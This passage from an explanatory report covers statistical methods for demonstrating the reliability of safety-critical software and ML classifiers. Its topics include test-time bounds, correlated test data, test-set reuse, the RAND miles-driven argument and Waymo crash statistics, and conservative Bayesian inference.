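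They then asked how much testers could gain by running the software faster than real time. Let R be the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, t the length of a mission, and P the highest acceptable probability of failure per mission. The expected time to the first failure on test is approximately

D = R · K · t / P

The mission contains K · t inputs, so the software can fail on at most about P / (K · t) of them, and it takes the inverse of that number of tests to see one failure on average. For a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, and a tenth of a second per test, the results depend heavily on how often the system receives an input:

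| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

In principle, testers could confirm extreme reliability for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly, but Butler and Finelli thought this was little help in practice. Testers cannot choose K, and a flight-control computer reads its inputs at least ten times a second. Systems that act less often also tend to need more computing time per input, so R rises as K falls.

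### From scarce computing time to scarce data

The objection about R is weaker for an image classifier. A network that processes 1,000 stored images a second gets through a million in 17 minutes. Suppose the truck's classifier sees 10 frames a second, and the target is at most one failed frame in a million hours of driving. With R at a thousandth of a second, the formula gives 36 million seconds, which is about 14 months on one processor or 10 hours on a thousand.

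But the formula assumes that the inputs already exist. Those 10 hours of computing would use 36 billion frames, or a million hours of footage, which cameras can only record in real time. A 95% claim would take 3 million hours of footage. Faster processors shorten the test but not the time needed to collect its data.

Counting encounters instead of frames reduces the number of tests needed, but supporting a claim of very rare failure remains difficult. If an hour of footage contains three encounters with people, a claim of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters at 95% confidence needs about 1,000 hours of footage, which a small fleet could record in a few weeks. A claim of 1 in a million needs about a million hours, containing 3 million encounters. Someone must also establish whether a person was present in each encounter. At a minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of one person's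 working time.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* likewise describes obtaining enough labelled data as very time-consuming, and recommends generating simulated tests as well. Simulation can produce any number of images, but someone then has to show that they resemble real ones closely enough. Altering existing images helps even less. If engineers rotate, crop or darken 3,000 photographs to make 3 million, they still have only 3,000 encounters with people.

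Representative data are harder to get than other data. Most programs have hours of footage from convenient places, such as the developer's own test track on clear days, but that footage does not follow the operational profile. In practice, the number of fresh, labelled and representative encounters a program can collect therefore limits what it can claim about a modern classifier.

### What the count assumes

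The formulas above treat each test as a separate draw from the operational profile, with the same failure probability every time. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, this requires that each result be independent of earlier ones, that the failure probability stay constant, and that the testers detect every failure. In 2022 Daniels and Tudor called this way of modelling software flawed. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples did not meet the conditions. The mathematics therefore still holds, but an assessor must show that a particular test meets the conditions.

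*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a trained component's failure probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so the assessment has to state how long that is.

For the failure probability to stay constant, the component must also stay the same. This includes the network's weights, the score above which the classifier reports a person, and the software that resizes and sharpens the image before the network receives it. If engineers test the network on a large server and then compress it to fit the truck's computer, they have tested a different component from the one the truck runs.

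In the reactor example, it was convenient to draw all the demands at random and then run them in batches by type of accident. Littlewood and Wright point out that this order is acceptable as long as the testers run the whole set. If they stop at the first failure, they cannot use the number of successes before it, because the sorting determined which demands came first.

### Correlated frames

The most common way to overstate a count is to treat related results as independent. Suppose that testers have a million frames from 1,000 encounters, each 1,000 frames long. Because misses bunch together in neighbouring frames, these results carry much less information than a million independent tests would. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would carry as much information:

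n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames and m is the number in each encounter. The correlation ρ measures how similar the results within an encounter are. It is 0 if the result for one frame doesn't help predict another, and 1 if all the frames in an encounter succeed or fail together. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5, and the million frames are equivalent to about 2,000 independent tests. If none of the frames failed, the upper bound is about 1.5 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

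More frames from the same encounters would barely increase the effective sample size. If the testers deleted every second frame and ρ stayed at 0.5, it would drop only from 1,998 to 1,996. Adding another 1,000 encounters would double it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives that results from a single source can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent results. With ρ at 0.5, one encounter is therefore worth less than two independent tests, however long the camera records it.

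Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With ρ at 0.1, the million frames would be equivalent to about 9,900 independent tests. Correlations in real test sets vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has groups of about 45 questions, each built from one rule. Its results have a within-group correlation of about 0.9, so the benchmark is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. The correlation was weaker in *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tested models on 27,000 trials drawn from 704 videos. Accounting for the grouping made its confidence intervals up to 2.12 times wider, which corresponds to about 6,000 independent trials in the worst case.

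The formula is an approximation based on the variance of the results. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) stresses that the effective sample size is not an exact replacement for the sample size and that it depends on what one wants to estimate. In one of its experiments, the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Here, ρ is the correlation between failures, not between the classifier's confidence scores. Kaur also advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact bound, which requires a whole number of independent tests, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

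If no frame fails in a test, the data contain no information about how failures cluster. *Prediction or Persistence?* redraws whole videos at random 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. If the test had no failures, every redraw would give a failure rate of zero.

Testers can avoid estimating ρ by counting encounters instead of frames. If none of the 1,000 encounters contained a failed frame, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the probability that an encounter contains at least one. Because the encounters are equally long, the same bound applies to the failure probability per frame. This is twice the bound of 1.5 in 1,000 obtained with ρ at 0.5, but it does not require guessing ρ. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) similarly recommends using the number of independent groups as the main guide to sample size, since ρ is rarely known precisely.

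The rule of three requires the encounters to be independent, and they may not be. If all 1,000 took place during one week at one base, they share the weather, the season, the camera and many of the people, in the same uniforms. The sample is then closer to seven independent days than to 1,000 independent encounters, and seven is too few for the rule of three to give a useful bound.

### Reusing a test set

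The count also fails if the developers have already used the test images to train the model, tune it or choose between versions. A partial overlap with the training data is easy to overlook. If developers divide frames at random, frames from the same encounter end up in both the training set and the test set, so the network is tested on images much like those it was trained on. They should assign whole encounters to one set or the other, and preferably whole days or sites.

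Choosing a version by its test results is a less obvious way to overstate confidence. Suppose a developer has 50 versions of a classifier, all with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and runs each on 2,995 demands. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If those chances were independent, the developer would have a 92% chance of finding at least one version with no failures, and could present it as having a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Versions tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

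Theorists have studied this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst uses the results of earlier analyses of a dataset to choose the next one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated the danger on artificial data and proposed a method that limits what the analyst learns about the reserved set.

Reusing test sets has often done less harm in practice than the theory allows. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections reused for years, by following the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images, not to reuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that models that improved on the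 old sets mostly improved on the new ones too. It also cites work showing that test sets with more classes are harder to overfit.

This evidence is only mildly reassuring for a safety claim. It concerns models that get several images in a hundred wrong, where a few lucky answers barely change the score. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 2,995 demands is decided by about three failures. A developer who knows which images cause them can eliminate these failures without otherwise improving the classifier. A detector that reports only whether a person is present also lacks the protection of having many classes.

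Testers can reuse a test set safely if they keep the images from the developers and tell them only whether each version passed. Before the tenth attempt, the developers would know only that nine versions had failed, so the images could not have guided their changes in any other way. The calculation for repeated attempts on fresh data then also applies to a single sealed set, so if the set contains 5.3/p demands, the chance that any of ten attempts passes by luck is at most 5%. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, that takes about 5,300 demands, compared with 53,000 if every attempt needed new ones. If the testers release even the failed images, they have to collect a new set.

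## The argument from miles of driving

The best-known use of these calculations concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles, so the report concluded that developers cannot show this before release. The conclusion depends on assumptions about human drivers, the vehicle and the size of the fleet, and driverless cars have now driven enough miles to check some of them.

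### Three calculations about deaths

Kalra and Paddock use the death rate from human driving as their benchmark. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treat this figure as exact. They also assume that a driverless vehicle has the same small chance of a fatal failure on every mile, so a mile replaces a demand in the zero-failure test. Their hypothetical test fleet has 100 vehicles that drive 24 hours a day, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, covering 21.9 million miles a year. This was generous in 2016, when Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

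The easiest claim to support is that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the benchmark. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles, or 12.5 years, if nobody dies during the test. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would require about 64 million miles.

A developer may instead want to estimate the death rate itself, say to within 20%. The relative margin of error is about 1.96/√x, where x is the number of deaths, so the developer would have to wait for (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. If the fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

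The third calculation is for showing that the fleet is better than human drivers by a given margin. If H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the distance needed at 95% confidence is about

n = λ · ((1.645 + z) / (H − λ))²

Here z depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that it will detect a real improvement. For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one and a power of 80%, z is 0.842 and n is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years. With a power of 50%, z is 0 and n falls to about 5 billion miles, or 225 years, but the test would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. The RAND report and the journal version, *Driving to safety* (2016), contain both figures, but their summary tables use 11 billion, which is the better one to cite.

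Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
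| 20% better than the human rate, 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. A fleet with only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, while one with 80% fewer would need far less than 11 billion. An exact calculation gives the safer fleet an 87% chance of proving itself better than human drivers after 580 million miles, in a test that allows at most two deaths. Driving that far would take 100 vehicles 26 years, but a large commercial fleet could do it in much less time.

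The required distance also depends on what the test must show. Kalra and Paddock mention that society might accept driverless cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers, if it expected them to be better. If the permitted rate were 20% above the human rate and the true rate 20% below it, the gap to detect would double and the required distance would fall to a quarter, or about 2.8 billion miles.

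### The human benchmark

The benchmark is less certain than the calculations assume. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that a single year's figure is only an estimate. The decline then stopped, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4, with a rise to 1.37 during the pandemic. A higher human death rate shortens the zero-death test. At 1.37, the test would need 219 million miles, about a fifth fewer than at 1.09.

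Kalra and Paddock used the rate for all US roads because they had in mind a vehicle that could drive anywhere. A driverless taxi that serves only a few cities needs a local benchmark. According to Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in the parts of Phoenix it serves, and 0.39 in San Francisco. Comparing a fleet with drivers in the wrong city could therefore make it look about four times safer or more dangerous.

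The units also differ, because national statistics usually count crashes, while a fleet operator counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, including those that other drivers cause. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the US rates for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that drove exactly like people would therefore appear to crash 1.7 times as often as they do if analysts compared its rate with the figure for crashes. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles also counts crashes, so it is too strict for a small fleet in ordinary traffic.

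### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the zero-death calculation. For the same distance on the same kinds of streets, the company's published comparison implies roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
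| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

All three differences are statistically clear, as are the reductions in crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Collisions at intersections in which an airbag deployed fell by 95%, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 41%, and head-on ones showed no clear difference.

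In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million Waymo miles with human driving and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

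There is no such result for deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's fault. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher, told Zipper that this rate, one per 64 million miles, is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal crash in about 18 million miles to one in about 520 million, so Waymo's rate could be more than four times the human figure or less than a sixth of it. The comparison also has the mismatch of units described above, which makes Waymo look worse.

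Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a finding on deaths, and does not report deaths separately. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a similar figure for a fleet with a death rate about 40% lower than that of human drivers.

### From injuries to deaths

Because deaths are so rare, injuries or crashes can be used as a surrogate outcome, a more frequent event that stands in for the one of interest. This is only safe if the surrogate leads to death about as often in the new fleet as among human drivers. If a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, its remaining ones would have to be 5.6 times as likely to kill someone for the fleet's death rate to match theirs. With 68% fewer crashes, the factor would be only 3.1.

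A factor of 5.6 seems unlikely, but driverless fleets crash differently from people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal reports from all US operators of automated driving systems with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. These differences could make the average driverless crash more or less deadly than a human one, and we can't tell which from the injury rate alone.

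Waymo's category of serious injury or death is closer to the outcome of interest, but it contains only about three crashes, two of which appear to be the fatal ones. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. The fleet's record is excellent for serious crashes as a group, but its record on deaths alone is still compatible with no improvement over human drivers.

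A person missed by the uncrewed truck's classifier is likewise a surrogate for a death. To estimate the probability of a death, analysts must also estimate how often a miss leads to a collision and how often a collision kills.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Henry Liu, who directs a transportation research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that comparing Waymo with ordinary human driving is unfair because Waymo mostly drives on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This is a good objection to using the national average, but a much weaker one to Waymo's own comparison, which excludes freeways and gives most weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

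About half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, and Koopman objects that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when someone was in the vehicle. Occupancy therefore explained about 42% of the gap. It cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

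Waymo also raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The choice of comparison group is also disputable. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, but a city might care more about whether robotaxis are safer than the professional drivers they would replace. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that a third of the evidence is one crash in San Francisco. A Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. If there were only three crashes, a fleet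 exactly as safe as the ride-hail drivers would have a crash rate at least this high about a third of the time.

Another criticism is that Waymo's figures describe the vehicles and remote staff together, because the staff help the vehicles in difficult situations. The figures also combine many versions of the software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, the same principle as restarting a test after a fix. Even at 4 million miles a week, one version would need more than a year to complete 275 million miles. Because Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator.

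Zipper concludes that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. The reply is more convincing about injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, because human drivers there have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, and neither empty vehicles nor underreporting comes close to explaining a difference of that size. Zipper's caution is justified for deaths, other companies and other roads. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California issued the order in November 2026 after Waymo's cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's comparison could not have revealed this hazard, because its 271 million miles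 do not include freeways.

### Evidence that arrived after release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before it had driven most of these miles, so the crash statistics were not available when it first had to decide. The company describes them as validation after deployment. It decides whether to release a new version by other means, including simulation, road tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The statistics can support that process in hindsight.

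Kalra and Paddock's practical conclusion has therefore held up. No company demonstrated a low death rate by test-driving before release, and the largest fleet still hasn't demonstrated one six years after its launch. They were too pessimistic only about what would happen later, because they calculated times for 100 vehicles and mostly discussed modest improvements. Commercial service provided far more miles than a test program could, and the reduction in injuries was large enough to detect early. They had recommended pilot studies, with rules that change as evidence accumulates. (In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock disclosed that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and stated that neither the spouse nor Google influenced the work.)

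### Military fleets

A military program has the same problem but drives far fewer miles. Suppose an army has 20 uncrewed trucks that each drive 10 hours a week at 15 miles per hour. Together they would drive 156,000 miles a year and take nearly 1,800 years to reach 275 million miles. Even the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that they match the national crash rate would take about 10 years, and the army would probably replace the cameras, the software or the trucks before then.

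But MIL-STD-882E does not require a program to match human drivers, and it lets the program choose a mission as the unit of exposure. If a typical mission is 50 miles, the army could drive 2,995 missions without a collision to support a claim that the probability of hitting someone is below 1 in 1,000 per mission. That is about 150,000 miles, or roughly a year of driving. The hazard would then be at level D, Remote, and the risk for a Catastrophic mishap would be Serious instead of High. To reach Improbable, the army would need about 3 million missions without a collision, or 960 years of driving. Kalra and Paddock's argument therefore rules out demonstrating the lowest probabilities by driving, but not modest ones that still affect who has to accept the risk.

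The calculation for proving an improvement over people is harder to transfer. It works on public roads because police record crashes and governments estimate mileage. An army could compile similar data on its own truck drivers from accident reports and odometer readings. But many other tasks, such as spotting a camouflaged person through a thermal camera, have no agreed figure for how often soldiers fail. Staged trials that give soldiers and the component the same scenes could produce one. Without that figure, a program can still compare the component with a fixed limit, but it cannot show that more people would die if soldiers kept doing the job.

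Wartime use is the biggest difference. Waymo's record is informative because the streets its vehicles will drive next month resemble those they drove last month. A truck that has spent five years on supply routes between peaceful bases has been exposed to little smoke, wreckage or damage to its own sensors, and no enemy has looked for ways to make its classifier fail. More miles on the same routes would narrow the bound for peacetime driving but provide no evidence about these conditions. Exercises can reproduce some of them, but usually for a few hours at a time and with soldiers playing the enemy.

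An army cannot easily copy Waymo's solution of collecting the evidence in service. It could start with deliveries on a closed base and gradually extend the trucks' routes, which would provide useful evidence about peacetime collisions. But it could collect wartime miles only by relying on the trucks in a war, and the fighting might end, or the enemy might change tactics, before the trucks had driven enough miles to support an estimate. The program should therefore state that its peacetime bound applies only to peacetime, and estimate the wartime risk separately, with its own evidence.

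## Using what is known before the test

A zero-failure test needs the same number of demands whether the truck's classifier comes from an experienced team or from a student's weekend project. Bayesian estimation lets an assessor take that background into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that states how plausible each failure rate is before the test. The results then shift weight towards the rates that made those results likely, which gives an updated distribution, the posterior. If the component fails k times in n independent demands,

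posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose an assessor considers only two failure rates for the classifier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and finds them equally plausible. The classifier then detects everyone in 2,995 encounters. This result had a 74% chance at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one, so the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%. Unlike a classical confidence level, this is a probability for the particular classifier being tested, but it depends on the assessor's initial 50%.

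### Even odds after a long clean run

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that a clean record proves little to someone without useful prior knowledge. One way to represent such ignorance is to treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean demands, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

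(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is just over one half, so after 1,000 clean encounters, the assessor can be only about 50% sure that the next 1,000 will be clean too. To be 99% sure, the assessor would need about 99,000 clean encounters.

Littlewood and Strigini had in mind aircraft equipment that was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Even a billion hours of testing without a failure, which nobody could run, would give only a 50% chance of another billion. Adding evidence from design and good engineering practice allowed stronger claims, but they thought these would often still fall several orders of magnitude short. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found their message still valid. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as the 1 in 10,000 that others had read into the original article, because the limit depends on the system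 and the available evidence.

An even spread is a strong assumption. It implies a 90% chance that the component fails more than one demand in ten, which is far too pessimistic for any classifier that a team would submit for a safety test. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assessors with little knowledge, gives more weight to very low and very high rates. Under that prior, the chance of a second clean run as long as the first is about 71%, compared with roughly 50% under the even spread, so the result depends on the choice of prior.

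### Why the prior dominates when nothing fails

When a component fails often enough during a test, the failures largely determine the estimate of its failure probability. A test with no failures only makes high failure rates implausible. In a test of 10,000 demands, a component that fails once in a million demands has a 99% chance of showing no failures, and one that fails once in a billion has a 99.999% chance. A test with no failures therefore barely changes the assessor's opinion about which of these two rates is more likely.

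Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, compare three assessors whose priors all have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The priors differ only in shape, but standard Bayesian updating gives very different answers for a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000:

| Confidence in the claim before the test | After 10,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% |
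|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 27,400 |
| 63% | 86% | about 20,000 |
| 83% | 98% | about 4,800 |

If the component had failed 500 times in a million demands, all three assessors would estimate its failure rate at about 5 in 10,000. With no failures, one assessor needs nearly six times as many demands as another, because their prior distributions differ in shape in a way that few people could defend.

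### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior but can often justify a few statements about it. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only those statements. In their version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than the developers' engineering goal, ε. The assessor also states a lower bound, p_l, on the rate. For example, no car has a death rate of zero, because a burst tyre can kill someone however good the software is.

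Infinitely many priors satisfy these two statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method as updating every one of these priors in the usual way and keeping the worst result. A theorem identifies the worst prior directly, so the assessor doesn't have to update them one at a time.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than the goal, and the component has passed n demands without a failure. Any prior divides its weight among rates up to the goal, rates between the goal and p, and rates above p. Weight in the middle range supports the claim, but the assessor's statements do not require any there, so the worst prior moves it all above p. The weight above p is then 1 − θ. It does the most damage just above p, where an unacceptable component has the best chance of passing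 the test by luck. The remaining weight, θ, does the least good at the goal itself, where an acceptable component is most likely to fail during the test. The worst prior therefore has just two points, and the confidence it gives is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

To reach a confidence of c, the component needs approximately this many clean demands:

n ≈ [ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

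The numerator is the difference between the logarithm of the odds the assessor wants and the logarithm of the odds the assessor started with. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. If θ is 90%, the starting odds are 9 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them.

### What prior confidence saves

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the RAND study's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assumed that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and asked how many miles without a death would show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The answer was 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. The same formula gives the other mileages below and the figures for the truck, which assume that its developers aim for 1 miss in 10,000 encounters and claim 1 in 1,000.

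| Confidence θ that the component meets the goal | Miles without a death | Truck encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5,710 |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,270 |
| 80% | 144 million | 1,730 |
| 90% | 69 million | 830 |
| Classical test, no prior | 275 million | 2,995 |

The classical method requires about as many tests as an assessor would need after starting with even odds that the component meets its goal. Prior knowledge therefore reduces testing only for an assessor who starts out clearly more confident than that.

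When θ is 90%, most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence in the claim from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started with θ at 95% would not need to test. Testing alone would need about 27.5 billion miles without a death to support the prior belief that the cars are 100 times safer than people.

### Claims beyond the goal

With these statements as the only prior knowledge, no amount of testing supports a claim stricter than the goal. Suppose the truck's developers want to claim 1 miss in 20,000 encounters, although their goal was 1 in 10,000. The assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but has not said how that 90% is spread over the rates up to that limit. One permitted prior puts all of it at exactly 1 in 10,000, leaving zero probability at 1 in 20,000 or below. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability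 of each rate by the likelihood of the results, so the probability of those lower rates remains zero after any number of encounters without a miss.

Claims just above the goal also require many demands, because the number needed grows as p approaches ε. With θ at 90%, CBI needs more demands than the classical test for any claim less than about a third above the goal. An assessor can avoid this by justifying some confidence in a lower failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues allow. Without that justification, the assessor can still use the classical bound, and a very long test without failures is good evidence for it.

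A worst-case prior is also conservative only for the question it was derived for. Suppose the truck has completed 100 clean encounters, with θ at 90% and a goal of 1 in 10,000. The two-point prior that is worst for a claim of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected failure rate of about 1.8 in 10,000. Another permitted prior, which puts the remaining 10% of the probability at a rate of 1 in 100, gives about 4.9 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question gives overly optimistic results.

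### After one death

The floor p_l has no effect after a test without failures, but it matters a great deal after a failure. If the cars killed someone only once in a quadrillion miles, a death during testing would be extremely unlikely. After a death, the favourable weight in the worst prior therefore lies at the floor instead of the goal, because that is where the death is the strongest evidence against the car being safe.

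The paper's examples set θ at 90% and the floor at one death per quadrillion miles. With these values, a single death during testing raises the mileage needed to support a claim of matching human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The classical method requires about 435 million miles for a test with one death. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculated 3.9 billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under an even-spread prior. In an example with 43 deaths and a claim of 8.72 per billion miles, the total was 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under the even-spread prior.

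These calculations assume that the company leaves the car unchanged, blames bad luck and asks to continue testing. They also depend on the floor, which nobody can measure. Raising it to one death per trillion miles, which is still far safer than any car has been shown to be, cuts the total after one death from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. An assessor who expects failures should therefore try several floors before relying on the result.

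### When the log omits the type of failure

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed that an assessor can use CBI correctly and still be far too optimistic if the records leave out a relevant detail. Their example is again a classifier that acts as a safety monitor. Some logs record that it was wrong, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the total failure probability is extremely low, but knows little about how it divides between missed dangers and false alarms. A good classifier might then be one whose rare failures are nearly all false alarms. Such a classifier could easily have produced a failure logged without its type, but a missed danger is almost impossible for it, so a log that records one counts strongly against the belief that the component is good. A recorded false alarm has the same effect, because a good classifier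 might instead be one whose rare failures are nearly all missed dangers. Recording either type therefore leaves the cautious assessor with less confidence than recording only that a failure occurred.

The size of the effect depends on which floors the assessor sets. A floor on only the total failure probability leaves open the possibility that a good classifier might be incapable of one type of failure. A single failure whose type is known then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. With a separate floor of one in a quadrillion for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, the classifier fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who does not know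 it.

The result of CBI is the worst case only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor supplies. A workable remedy from Salako and Muhammad is to calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types that could add up to the total number of failures, and keep the lowest. If the test had no failures, there are no types to distinguish, and all their calculations require the same number of failure-free decisions.

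The total loss of confidence comes from allowing for a classifier that makes one type of error and never the other, which few engineers would expect. But the practical lesson also holds under less extreme beliefs. A truck program that counts only missed people avoids confusing them with false alarms, but its log could still omit whether each miss happened in daylight or on a rainy night. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2026) criticises assessments that use one failure rate for all driving conditions. According to Salako and Muhammad, Popov's comparison found that CBI with a single rate was not always more cautious than a model that separated the conditions.

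### When a clean record becomes suspicious

CBI normally assumes that test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad also examined an assessor who mostly accepts this assumption but has some doubt. As tests without failures accumulate, that assessor's worst-case confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would under independence, but then it levels off and eventually falls towards zero.

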